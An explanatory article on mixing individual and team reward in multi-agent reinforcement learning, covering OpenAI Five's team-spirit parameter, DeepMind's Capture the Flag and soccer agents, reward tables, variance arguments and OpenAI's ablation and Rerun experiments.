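# Mixing individual and team reward in agents trained for team games

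## Individual reward, team reward and the games

Agents that play on a team can learn from two kinds of reward. *Individual reward* goes to one agent for events it caused itself, such as collecting gold. *Team reward*, such as the reward for winning, goes equally to every team member. Three systems from 2018 and 2019 made mixing the two well known. The AI company OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, trained agents for Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena, and later for simulated two-a-side soccer.

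All three relied on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The thing that learns is a *policy*, a rule that takes what an agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each action open to it. The agent acts, the game moves on, a number (the reward) comes back, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that preceded more reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, the Capture the Flag paper, write the aim as making the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

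$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a game with $T$ steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. Its exact value matters a great deal because it determines how far ahead the agent looks. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) convert the discount factor into a time horizon by dividing the game time per step (0.133 seconds in their system) by $1-\gamma$. A discount factor of 0.9993 then gives a horizon of about three minutes.

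The soccer paper, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), uses a Markov game, the standard model for a game with several players. The players share one changing state of the world, but each has its own observations, actions and reward function, and tries to maximize its own discounted sum of rewards. The definition doesn't include teams, so players are teammates only to the extent that their reward functions agree.

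### The dilemma in one attack

Suppose player A has the ball at a poor angle and will score with probability 0.2 if it shoots. If it passes to B, who stands in front of the goal, the team will score with probability 0.5. Under pure individual reward, where only the scorer gets a point, A's expected reward is 0.2 for shooting and 0 for passing. Training therefore pushes A to shoot, and the team loses an average of 0.3 goals per attack. B learns that it earns nothing by waiting in a good position but might earn a point by taking the ball from A, so the two teammates compete for the same reward.

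If every member of the team instead receives 1 point for any goal, passing is worth 0.5 to A and shooting 0.2, so A has the right incentive. But a third teammate, C, who spent the attack running in circles near the halfway line, also receives the point. The training algorithm uses only the fact that circling came before a reward, so it makes circling a little more likely. These errors cancel on average, because C would have received the same point for any other action that didn't affect the attack, but this takes many attacks. Meanwhile, C is *free riding*, which means it collects a share of the team's reward while contributing little to it.

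Team reward can cause a worse problem than noise. If A and B already play decently and C is still clumsy, C's attempts to join in will spoil some attacks and lower everyone's reward, including C's, so C learns to keep out of the way. Liu and colleagues describe this failure, in which one agent learns a reasonable policy first and that discourages its teammate from exploring. Matthew Hausknecht had observed it in 2016. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues named it the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) and traced it to each agent seeing only part of the game. A "selfish" agent is one whose training has raised its own reward at the team's expense, and neither it nor a "lazy" agent acts from a motive.

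Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a team-wide reward need a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Some algorithms that also use individual rewards need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. The gap is serious for a thousand agents but modest for teams of two or five, and we can't predict from a worst-case bound how many fewer examples a particular Dota team would need.

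In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) ran one learning algorithm on two scenarios of a foraging game, once with each agent's own reward and once with the sum of all agents' rewards. Team reward led to cooperation in both scenarios, but they warn that its learning signal grows noisier as agents are added. Agents can learn faster from individual reward, especially when there are many of them, but they can settle on inferior play when the task requires cooperation. Le and Ta use the comparison to motivate their own method, so it is better read as an illustration of these effects than as a measurement of their size.

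The same two concerns have since come up in work on teams of language models. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) aims to prevent *credit hoarding*, in which one agent dominates the work and suppresses the others to inflate its own credit. *COSAC* (2026) is motivated by the opposite problem, that a single shared reward is not enough to determine what each agent contributed.

### Terms that the three systems share

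**Sparse and shaped reward.** Sparse reward comes only with rare decisive events, such as a goal or the final result. Each agent takes 4,500 actions in a Capture the Flag match and about 20,000 in a Dota 2 game, but the final result comes only once. Jaderberg and colleagues found that agents learned nothing from the result alone. To their surprise, Berner and colleagues found that their agents did learn from it, well enough to beat a hand-coded opponent, though they needed far more games than with shaped reward. Shaped reward is extra, frequent reward for events that the designers think lead to winning. The agent may pursue those events for their own sake. Shaped reward also tends to be individual, because one agent usually causes each small event, but it can be shared by a team. For example, OpenAI gave all five heroes a shaped reward when an enemy tower fell.

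**Credit assignment** means working out which agent's action, and which moment, caused a later reward. A Dota 2 game with five heroes and 20,000 steps involves about 100,000 decisions before the result. Changing the mix of individual and team reward is one way to make credit assignment easier, but there are others. Sunehag and colleagues kept a single team reward and trained a network to split the team's expected total into a part for each agent. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model's rankings to create dense individual rewards. In one plotted episode of a rescue game, an agent lost reward when its partner made progress and the agent itself did nothing useful.

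**Self-play.** In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. Its five heroes ran on copies of one network, with an extra input indicating which hero each copy controlled. DeepMind drew each agent's teammates and opponents from a population of separately learning agents, 30 for Capture the Flag and 32 for soccer, so an agent could not rely on its teammates behaving as it did.

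**Population-based training (PBT)** trains many agents at once and replaces weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. It chooses which agents to copy and which to replace by a score called *fitness*. PBT alters the settings of the copies' learning algorithm and, in both DeepMind systems, their *internal reward*, the weighted sum of game events from which an agent learns.

**Skill ratings.** Elo and TrueSkill turn match results into a number from which one can predict who will win. In the Elo system a side whose rating is $d$ points higher wins with probability

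$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Elo comes from chess, and a team game needs a further assumption about how players' ratings combine. Jaderberg and colleagues add up the ratings of teammates, while Liu and colleagues average them. If each of two partners is 100 points better than each opponent, the first rule predicts a 76% chance of winning and the second 64%. OpenAI used TrueSkill, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means an 80% chance of winning.

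### Where the two levels can meet

Designers can blend individual and team reward in the *reward formula*, the calculation that turns game events into the number an agent learns from. They can also change the blend on a *schedule*, so that an agent learns mostly from individual reward early in training and mostly from team reward later. Or they can leave the agent's reward fairly selfish and base its *fitness*, the score that population-based training (PBT) uses to decide which agents to copy, on team wins. An agent may then chase the ball for its own points, but if its teams keep losing, PBT overwrites it with a copy of an agent whose reward weights led to more wins.

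| System | Reward formula | Schedule | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | A number called team spirit sets how far the team's average replaces each hero's own reward | OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 | None: a single agent in training, and TrueSkill only measured it |
| Capture the Flag | Separate weights for the agent's own deeds, its teammate's and its opponents' | No planned schedule: the weights change as PBT alters and selects them | Elo rating of each agent, worked out from team results |
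| Two-a-side soccer | Weights for goals scored, goals conceded and two shaped rewards | No planned schedule: PBT changes the weights and a discount factor for each | Elo rating of each agent, worked out from team results |

The middle column includes two different kinds of change. People at OpenAI decided to raise team spirit, so the rise itself is not evidence about what works. In the DeepMind systems, nobody chose how the weights changed, so their movement is a result that needs explaining. The fitness column also needs qualifying, because PBT selects individual agents based on wins they shared with a partner.

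### What a selfish player would do in each game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Weak computer-controlled units called "creeps" walk towards each base in a steady stream. The hero that lands the killing blow on an enemy creep, called the *last hit*, earns gold to spend on items that make the hero stronger. Teammates near the same dying creep therefore compete for its gold, although human teams commonly leave gold to the heroes who can make the best use of it.

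Berner and colleagues' shaped reward shows how strong the pull toward individual reward could be. A last hit was worth about 0.4 to the hero that landed it and winning was worth 5 to each hero, so in the opening minutes about a dozen last hits were worth as much as winning. Discounting reduces the relative value of a win much further. With a three-minute horizon, a win forty minutes away counts for less than two millionths of its face value, and even with the fourteen-minute horizon that OpenAI Five reached by the end of training, it counts for about 6%. A hero that learned only from its own reward would take last hits that a teammate needed more. Since it lost 1 point for its own death and nothing for a teammate's, it would also tend to stay out of a rescue.

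DeepMind trained agents on a version of Capture the Flag in which two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team with more captures wins. To capture the flag, a player takes it from the opponents' base, carries it home and touches its own team's flag, which must be at the base. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base after a delay. If each player were rewarded only for its own captures, both teammates would run for the enemy flag, leaving nobody to guard their own. The rules discourage this slightly, because a team cannot score while its own flag is missing. But one of the teammates has to recover the flag, and each would gain most by leaving that to the other.

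Quake III's standard scoring already reduces rivalry between teammates. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, a player who makes a capture gets 6 points and the teammate gets 5. The teammate gets nothing when a player picks up or returns a flag, though, and players lose no points when the opponents score. A player who learned from those points would have little reason to compete with its teammate for captures, but also little reason to defend beyond the 2 points for tagging a flag carrier and the 1 point for returning its own flag.

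The soccer game is the simplest of the three. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and it can drive forwards or backwards, turn, and hop. It kicks by spinning hard enough to strike the ball with an arm. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Players move through one another, so there are no fouls, and a ball that leaves the pitch comes back automatically. Goals count for the whole team. However, one of the shaped rewards that Liu and colleagues added to get learning started can encourage selfish play, because it grows with a player's speed towards the ball. A player that maximised only that reward would head for the ball even when its teammate already had it, and two such players would crowd the same spot and leave the rest of the pitch empty. Neither would have a reason to pass, because passing sends the ball away from the player who makes the pass.

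## How team spirit mixes rewards in OpenAI Five

The five heroes of OpenAI Five had no channel for sending each other messages. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system, it described their teamwork as controlled by a single number, team spirit. In the notation that Berner and colleagues use in an appendix to the Dota 2 paper, hero $i$ learns from the reward

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

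Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's raw reward, which is its total reward from the latest game events before any sharing. The term $\bar{\rho}$ is the mean of the five teammates' raw rewards, and $\tau$ is team spirit, a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team mean is 0.2. With team spirit τ = 0, the hero keeps the whole point. At τ = 0.5, it gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and each teammate gets 0.1. At τ = 1, all five get 0.2. The five shares add up to 1 in every case because team spirit only moves reward between teammates.

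### What earned a reward

Members of the OpenAI team drew up the list of rewards at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and afterwards made only minor changes. They marked each reward either "Solo", for the hero that took the action, or "Team", for all five heroes at the full amount. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward | Heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
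| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks (a building in the enemy base) | 6 | Team |
| Losing the courier (a unit that carries items to the heroes) | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | Solo |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 for the whole health bar | Solo |
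| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |

The entries for kills and last hits are negative to offset part of the large reward the hero already gets for the gold and experience these events bring. A last hit still earns the hero about 0.4 in total.

OpenAI paid out two-thirds of a building's reward gradually, as the building lost health, and the rest when it fell. An outer tower therefore brought each hero up to 1.5 points during the attack and 0.75 at the end, so heroes got some feedback even from an attack that failed. Health followed a curve that made the last part of the bar the most valuable. If $x$ is the fraction of health that a hero has left, its health was worth 2 points times

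$$\frac{x+1-(1-x)^4}{2}$$

Under this formula, a hero loses about 0.56 points when its health drops from full to half, and about 1.44 points when it loses the other half. Dying subtracts another point. All of these changes count as Solo reward.

Team spirit does not affect Team rewards. If an event gives every hero the same amount $b$, the mean is also $b$, and each hero's final reward is $(1-\tau)b + \tau b = b$ for any $\tau$. If one hero earns a Solo reward of $s$, the mean is $s/5$, so that hero ends up with $(1-\tau)s + \tau s/5 = (1-4\tau/5)s$ and each teammate gets $\tau s/5$.

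Berner and colleagues note in the appendix that, at a team spirit (τ) of 1, the total amount of reward is five times higher for Team rewards than for Solo rewards. That ratio is the same at any value of τ. An outer tower adds 2.25 points to each of five heroes' rewards, or 11.25 in total, while a Solo reward of 2.25 adds only 2.25 to the team's total. Each hero's own reward shows this ratio only at τ = 1, when every hero receives 2.25 for the tower and 0.45 for the Solo event, no matter who caused it.

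Raising team spirit makes heroes share rewards, and it also makes each hero's own gold less valuable relative to buildings and victory. At τ = 1, a hero's own last hit is worth only 0.08 to it, so matching the reward for a win takes more than 60 last hits, compared with about a dozen at τ = 0, ignoring discounting. This would change the balance of incentives even for a hero with no teammates nearby to help or take gold from.

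In *dota 2 five*, a blog post written two days after the announcement, Irpan (2018) called team spirit the only direct encouragement for teamwork and found it interesting that a single number was good enough. The reward table weakens that reading, since the Team rewards for towers, barracks and winning give the heroes common goals even at τ = 0. Irpan also found the cooperation less surprising because each hero's input included the position, health and spell timers of its teammates, so it could work out what they had just done without messages.

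### The opponents' average and the clock

Before a hero learned from its reward, OpenAI adjusted it in two more ways. One was to subtract the average reward of the five opponents. With that step included, the hero's reward becomes

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho} - \bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the mean of the opponents' raw rewards. The ten heroes' rewards now add up to zero. OpenAI's stated purpose was to keep the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". In self-play both teams run on the same network or on close relatives of it, and without the subtraction both could do well by collecting gold side by side and leaving each other alone. The subtraction also produces rewards for defending. When the opponents destroy an outer tower, their average goes up by 2.25 and each defender loses that much.

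The term $\bar{e}$ doesn't contain τ, so taking 1 point away from an opponent is worth 0.2 to a hero at every level of team spirit. A teammate's gain of 1 point is worth τ/5. At τ = 0.3 that is 0.06, less than a third as much, and the two are equal only at τ = 1. Even at τ = 0, which Berner and colleagues describe as every hero for themselves, the team shares an interest in kills, because the −1 for an opponent that dies adds 0.2 to the reward of each of the five heroes.

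The remaining adjustment is for time. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that one who struggled to kill a single creep early on can later kill many with one stroke. The late game thus produces far more reward, and the training algorithm would have concentrated on it and neglected the opening. To counter this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

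where $T$ is the time in minutes since the game began. A reward shrinks to 36% of its listed value after twenty minutes and to about 10% after forty-five. The table lists a barracks at 6 and a win at 5, which would be a strange order of priorities, but a barracks that falls after half an hour brings only about 1.3, and the win still brings 5.

The time factor applies equally to all heroes, so it affects how a hero's loss compares with a teammate's gain only when the two happen at different times. Twenty minutes after the sacrifice, a teammate's extra gold counts for 36% of what it would have counted at the time of the sacrifice, and the discount factor reduces it further. A hero therefore needs a long time horizon as well as high team spirit to learn to give up gold early so that a teammate can dominate later.

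### What a sacrifice costs

The weights $1-4\tau/5$ and $\tau/5$ give an exchange rate between a hero's own reward and its teammate's. Suppose a hero gives up a Solo reward of $c$ and a teammate gains a Solo reward of $g$ as a result. The hero's final reward goes up only if

$$\frac{\tau}{5}\,g > \left(1-\frac{4\tau}{5}\right)c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{g}{c} > \frac{5}{\tau}-4$$

The figures below come from this formula, not from measurements of how the heroes behaved. The last column shows the reward a hero loses, $0.4(1-\tau)$, by leaving a last hit to a teammate when it is worth 0.4 to either of them.

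| Team spirit τ | Weight of the hero's own event | Weight of a teammate's event | Teammate's gain needed for each point given up | Cost of ceding a last hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no gain is enough | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

As τ rises, the gain a teammate needs to offset the hero's loss of reward falls steeply at first and then slowly. Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.5 halves that gain, but at 0.8 the hero still loses reward unless the teammate gains more than twice what the hero gives up. At τ = 1, and only there, a hero gets the same reward whichever of the five picks up the gold.

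When one sacrifice helps several teammates, their gains add up. Suppose a hero can save others by dying in their place, counting only the 1-point penalty for each death. Saving one teammate lowers the hero's reward unless team spirit (τ) is 1, where it breaks even. Saving all four raises the hero's reward only if τ is above 0.625. By this count, a hero trained at 0.5 would get more reward by surviving and letting all four teammates die.

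These figures include only the immediate rewards. A sacrifice can also increase a hero's expected reward by making a win more likely. A win adds 5 points to each winner's reward and subtracts 5 from each loser's, so the difference between winning and losing is 10 points for each hero. At τ = 0.3, ignoring discounting, ceding a last hit would make up for the lost reward if it raised the chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points. It's hard to imagine a single creep mattering that much, but the death of a whole team late in the game might well, so the rescue example exaggerates how selfish a far-sighted hero would be.

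The trade is much better if the sacrifice earns a Team reward. A hero that dies to bring down an outer tower loses 1 point and gains 2.25, for a net gain of 1.25 at τ = 0, when it learns only from its own raw reward. But this holds only if the tower would have survived without the sacrifice. If four teammates can destroy the tower on their own, the fifth gets the same 2.25 while collecting gold elsewhere. Low values of team spirit barely reduce this incentive to free ride, because team spirit doesn't change the tower reward and only slowly reduces the value of the gold.

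### Why OpenAI started low

Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately care about τ = 1, because they want the heroes to act for the success of the whole team. They started training at a lower value to reduce *gradient variance*. The gradient is the direction in which the training algorithm changes the network, estimated from a sample of play. The more these estimates vary between samples, the more games it takes to find out which actions helped. The researchers argue that a low team spirit early in training gives heroes a clearer reward for improving their own mechanical and tactical skill in fights.

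When team spirit is high, a teammate's penalty can outweigh the reward for a hero's own action. Suppose a hero lands a last hit worth 0.4 just as a teammate across the map dies and incurs a penalty of 1. At τ = 0.3, the hero's reward is 0.76 × 0.4 − 0.06 × 1, or about +0.24, so training makes the last hit more likely. At τ = 1, the reward is 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12, so training makes it slightly less likely, although the hero did nothing wrong. The reward changes sign at a team spirit of about 0.77.

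Over many moments such accidents average out. We can estimate how long this takes with a simple model in which the raw rewards of all five heroes fluctuate independently and by the same amount. The hero's own fluctuations then contribute $(1-4\tau/5)^2$ to the variance of its reward, and the four teammates together contribute $4(\tau/5)^2$. The last column below shows how much more play the hero needs to detect the same improvement in its own results.

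| Team spirit τ | Share of variance due to teammates | Play needed, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 1.79 |
| 1 | 80% | 5 |

In this model, noise increases the amount of play needed only slightly up to τ = 0.5, then much faster. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 would take very little extra play, while moving from 0.8 to 1 would nearly triple the amount. The opponents' average also adds noise at every setting, and this matters more as the hero's own share shrinks. If the opponents' rewards fluctuate in the same way, τ = 1 needs about eight times as much play as τ = 0, instead of five times.

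Sharing rewards reduces their variance. In the model without opponents, the variance of a hero's reward at τ = 1 is a fifth of what it is at τ = 0. But the hero's own contribution to that reward also shrinks to a fifth, and its size relative to the noise is what matters. OpenAI also divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so a uniformly smaller reward would have made little difference to training. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) considers the same dilution in the limit. It includes a theorem that, under shared reward, the information carried by one agent's actions goes to zero as the team grows, though a team of five is far from that limit.

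The model is crude in at least two ways. First, OpenAI's training algorithm compares rewards with predicted rewards, so a teammate's death adds noise only to the extent that the network didn't predict it. Second, heroes in the same fight tend to do well or badly together, partly because each hero's actions affect the others, so some of the model's noise is information about the hero's own play.

Later theory supports the general argument, though none of it concerns Dota 2. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) compared gradient estimates based on the joint action of all agents with estimates based on the agent's own action alone. The excess variance of the joint estimates grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of how much the agents' exploratory actions change the outcome. The squared term may help explain why noise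 is a particular problem early in training, when heroes act almost at random.

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of one agent's gradient under a shared reward approximately as

$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. With five agents and equal terms, four-fifths of the variance comes from the others, as in the bottom row of the table above. They measured the growth in a one-step game in which agents share the cost of overloading a set of resources, and the variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. In a separate task, assigning computing jobs to servers, two standard methods did about as well as their own method with two agents. With five agents the standard methods scored around −22 and −23, against −11 for theirs (closer to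 zero is better). That suggests the problem can already be serious in a team the size of OpenAI Five. However, their method also draws on a mathematical model of the task, so noise alone may not account for the gap.

Lowering team spirit reduces noise, but it shrinks every teammate's reward by the same factor. A hero that has just healed an ally gets the same small share of that ally's reward as a hero at the opposite end of the map. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) proposes a more selective method that treats an agent's learning signal as a sum of terms, one for its effect on each agent's future reward, and is meant to remove the terms for agents it doesn't affect. Removing these terms lowers the variance, and the agent still learns from the teammates whose results depend on it.

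When OpenAI first started using team spirit, it also tried varying the value from game to game. The engineers picked one of four values at random for each training game and gave it to the network as an input, hoping that the heroes would explore both very selfless and very selfish styles of play. They soon decided that this wasn't helping and turned it off.

### Shaping without a guarantee

Even at τ = 1 the heroes don't directly maximize their chance of winning. They maximize the team's average of a hand-made score, which is useful only if a higher score goes with more wins. There is a known way to add shaped rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it works if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

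$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the *potential* $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a value. Added up over a whole game, these rewards cancel except for the potential at the start and at the end. If all final states have a potential of zero, then every policy collects the same total from a given starting position, and the agent can't gain by chasing the extra reward for its own sake. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

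Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this idea but state that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero keeps its reward for gold even if it later loses the gold, so it can be rewarded again for earning it back. The time factor also prevents losses and gains from cancelling out. A hero that drops to half health at the start of a game loses 0.56 points but regains only 0.34 if it heals ten minutes later. Finally, the original guarantee covers a single agent in a Markov decision process (the one-player version of a Markov game), as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out, while a Dota 2 game has ten heroes learning at once.

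The abandoned experiment with random team spirit left 128 numbers in the network that no longer served a purpose but that training continued to adjust. While debugging, a member of the team found that setting all of them to zero made the agent better, with a win rate of about 55% against the unchanged version. Random changes to the same numbers always made it worse. Berner and colleagues don't know why zero was special. Their explanation for why months of training had missed the improvement is that the altered agent won more often but its shaped reward stayed about the same.

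## When team spirit was raised, and what the tests showed

The argument about noise supports starting with a low team spirit, but it doesn't establish when to raise it. OpenAI's engineers chose the timing by hand. During the ten-month run that produced OpenAI Five, they watched for plateaus in the agent's progress and then changed its settings, because testing each change in a separate experiment would have cost too much. They kept some changes and reversed others. Berner and colleagues don't claim that their final values are the best ones.

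### Two training runs, two schedules

Team spirit (τ) rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during the original run, which lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. Berner and colleagues don't say when it rose, but they mention that OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier to the game only after τ had reached 1, and they list that addition under November 28, 2018. The heroes therefore learned from pure team averages for at least about the last five months of the run.

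OpenAI Five played all nine of its major 2019 games in those months, against the professional teams SG Esports, Alliance and OG, and won every one. It had lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, in August 2018. In April 2019, OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. Team spirit should not be credited for it, because τ may have reached 1 before the 2018 losses.

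In its announcement of June 25, 2018, OpenAI gave a different range, writing that it raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over training. The two ranges most likely belong to different runs, because the announcement describes the system as of June 6, more than three weeks before the official start of the run in the paper. In a post about its August match, OpenAI (2018) wrote that it usually trained each major revision from scratch, and that the network it was then using had been learning since June 9. The time horizons also differ, since the discount factors in the announcement correspond to a horizon that grew from about 67 seconds to a little over seven minutes, whereas the horizon in the paper grew from one minute to fourteen. Still, OpenAI wrote the announcement for a general audience and may have rounded the numbers.

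OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from May 18 to July 12, 2019. (The paper's main text has it ending on June 12, but only the July date in the appendix leaves room for a change of settings on day 42.) The purpose was to check a technique that the team called *surgery*. Dota 2 and OpenAI's own code kept changing during the original run, so about every two weeks the engineers transferred the trained network into a new version of the system, trying not to lose any skill. Rerun started from random parameters and used the final version throughout. It also had a simpler schedule, with four planned changes of settings:

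| Day | Iteration | TrueSkill | Change that began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | Time horizon from 3 to 6 minutes |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | Bonus for varied actions cut to a tenth |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | Learning rate (the size of each update) cut to a tenth |

Each change took one to two days to complete. OpenAI also planned to raise team spirit to 1.0, lengthen the horizon to 14 minutes and reduce the learning rate further, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before these changes, and the team stopped it there.

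At TrueSkill 210, Rerun was far better than OpenAI's hand-coded opponent, which rates about 105 and can beat beginners but not amateurs. It was still far below the version that beat the world champions, which rates 254. That 44-point gap is more than five times the lead needed to win 80% of games. Rerun therefore learned a great deal with τ at 0.3, but it learned its best play with τ at 0.8.

In the week after day 13, team spirit was the only one of these four settings that differed from its starting value. Rerun gained 22 points that week and 13 over the following two weeks. The faster gain may not be due to team spirit, because progress on this scale tends to slow down anyway, and OpenAI had no second copy of Rerun with team spirit kept at 0.3 for comparison.

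### The team spirit ablation

Berner and colleagues did test team spirit directly in an ablation, an experiment that changes one component to measure its effect. They trained five agents with τ fixed at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept the other settings the same. The runs covered about a week of early training at one-eighth of Rerun's scale. The researchers then counted how many successive versions of the network each run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating $T$, and compared it with the default run at τ = 0.3:

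$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the default run needed to reach } T}{\text{versions this run needed to reach } T}$$

A speedup of 1.25 means that a run needed 20% fewer versions than the default.

Below TrueSkill 125, the agent with τ = 0 was the fastest. The agents with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the agent with τ = 0.5 was the fastest to reach both 150 and 175. Because versions are counted from the beginning of training, that agent must at some point have learned considerably faster than the agent with τ = 0 to make up for its slower start.

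Noise could explain why the agent with τ = 0 led early, but not why it later fell behind, since the lower value always has the advantage of less noise. By TrueSkill 150, some other effect of the higher value must have more than offset the extra noise.

The most obvious explanation for the faster improvement is cooperation. Once heroes can fight competently, they may gain more from learning to help each other than from polishing their own skills. But a higher τ also makes a hero's own gold worth less compared with towers and victory. At τ = 0.5, that gold counts for only 60% of its listed value, so the agent may have improved faster because it spent less time on gold and more on buildings. The ablation did not include a run at τ = 0 with every Solo reward cut to 60%, which could separate the two effects by changing the balance without any sharing between heroes.

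Some of the evidence also rests on a single run per setting. OpenAI couldn't repeat every experiment, so it trained four agents with identical default settings to measure how much results vary by chance. Their ratings differed by about 2 points, and the researchers used this figure to estimate the uncertainty of the speedups. A single run is enough to reveal a large difference, but the order of neighbouring values such as 0.3 and 0.5 is less certain.

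The more serious limitation is that the experiment ended early, at a rating of 175, which is 79 points below the version that beat the champions. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1, their ultimate goal, to be best later in training, but they presented this as a hypothesis that none of their runs tested.

It's hard to extrapolate from the small runs to the large ones. The batch, the amount of play averaged over for each update, was eight times larger in Rerun than in the small runs, and up to about 25 times larger in OpenAI Five. A larger batch averages out more noise, so a high team spirit should have done less harm in the full-scale runs and might have started to help sooner. But Berner and colleagues found that larger batches sped up training more at TrueSkill 175 than at 100. If that is because noise becomes a bigger obstacle as agents improve, then a high team spirit doesn't become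 less harmful with skill, and the only argument for τ = 1 late in training is that it is the right goal.

The ablation also did not test a schedule, since each agent kept the same value of τ throughout. Its results suggest that Rerun could have raised τ earlier. In the small runs, a τ of 0.5 was already ahead of 0.3 at TrueSkill 150, but Rerun stayed at 0.3 until TrueSkill 210. Berner and colleagues call Rerun's schedule "far from optimized" and think they could improve it significantly.

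The abandoned trial of random values adds little evidence about team spirit, because it was too short to show how such training would have turned out. The improvement from setting its 128 leftover parameters to zero is also weak evidence, because this changed how the heroes played but did not change the reward formula or τ. Once OpenAI had fixed the value, those parameters only added a constant to the input of the network's next layer, which already had an adjustable constant.

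### What Rerun implies

By the end of training, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions. Rerun had used about a fifth as much computation, and its team spirit (τ) had never passed 0.8, so part of each hero's reward was always individual. Heroes can therefore learn to play at this level without ever learning from pure team reward.

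The comparison doesn't show that a team spirit of 0.8 is as good as 1, because the two agents differed in many other ways. Rerun had the final game version, inputs and actions from the start, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than twenty rounds of surgery. Rerun also began with a full-size network, whereas OpenAI doubled the size of the main layer in OpenAI Five's network in August 2018. The learning rates, batch sizes and time horizons were different too. Berner and colleagues think surgery probably held OpenAI Five back, since its network levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun's reached.

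They also believed that Rerun would have kept improving, because its rating was still rising and settings "like learning rate and horizon" had not yet reached their final values. Team spirit's planned rise to 1.0 was also still to come, though they don't list it as an example. If τ = 1 helps only at the highest skill levels, the team stopped Rerun too early to see the benefit.

A fairer test would take one skilled agent, copy it, and continue training one copy with team spirit at 0.8 and the other at 1. OpenAI tested the time horizon in this way, taking a trained agent with a three-minute horizon and continuing its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. All the copies began with the same skills, so this experiment is much stronger evidence about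 the horizon than Rerun is about team spirit. Berner and colleagues report no such comparison for τ.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI designed another experiment to study shaped reward, but it also bears on team reward. The researchers removed every reward except the one for the result of the game. That is a Team reward, which team spirit doesn't affect, so the run in effect used only team reward.

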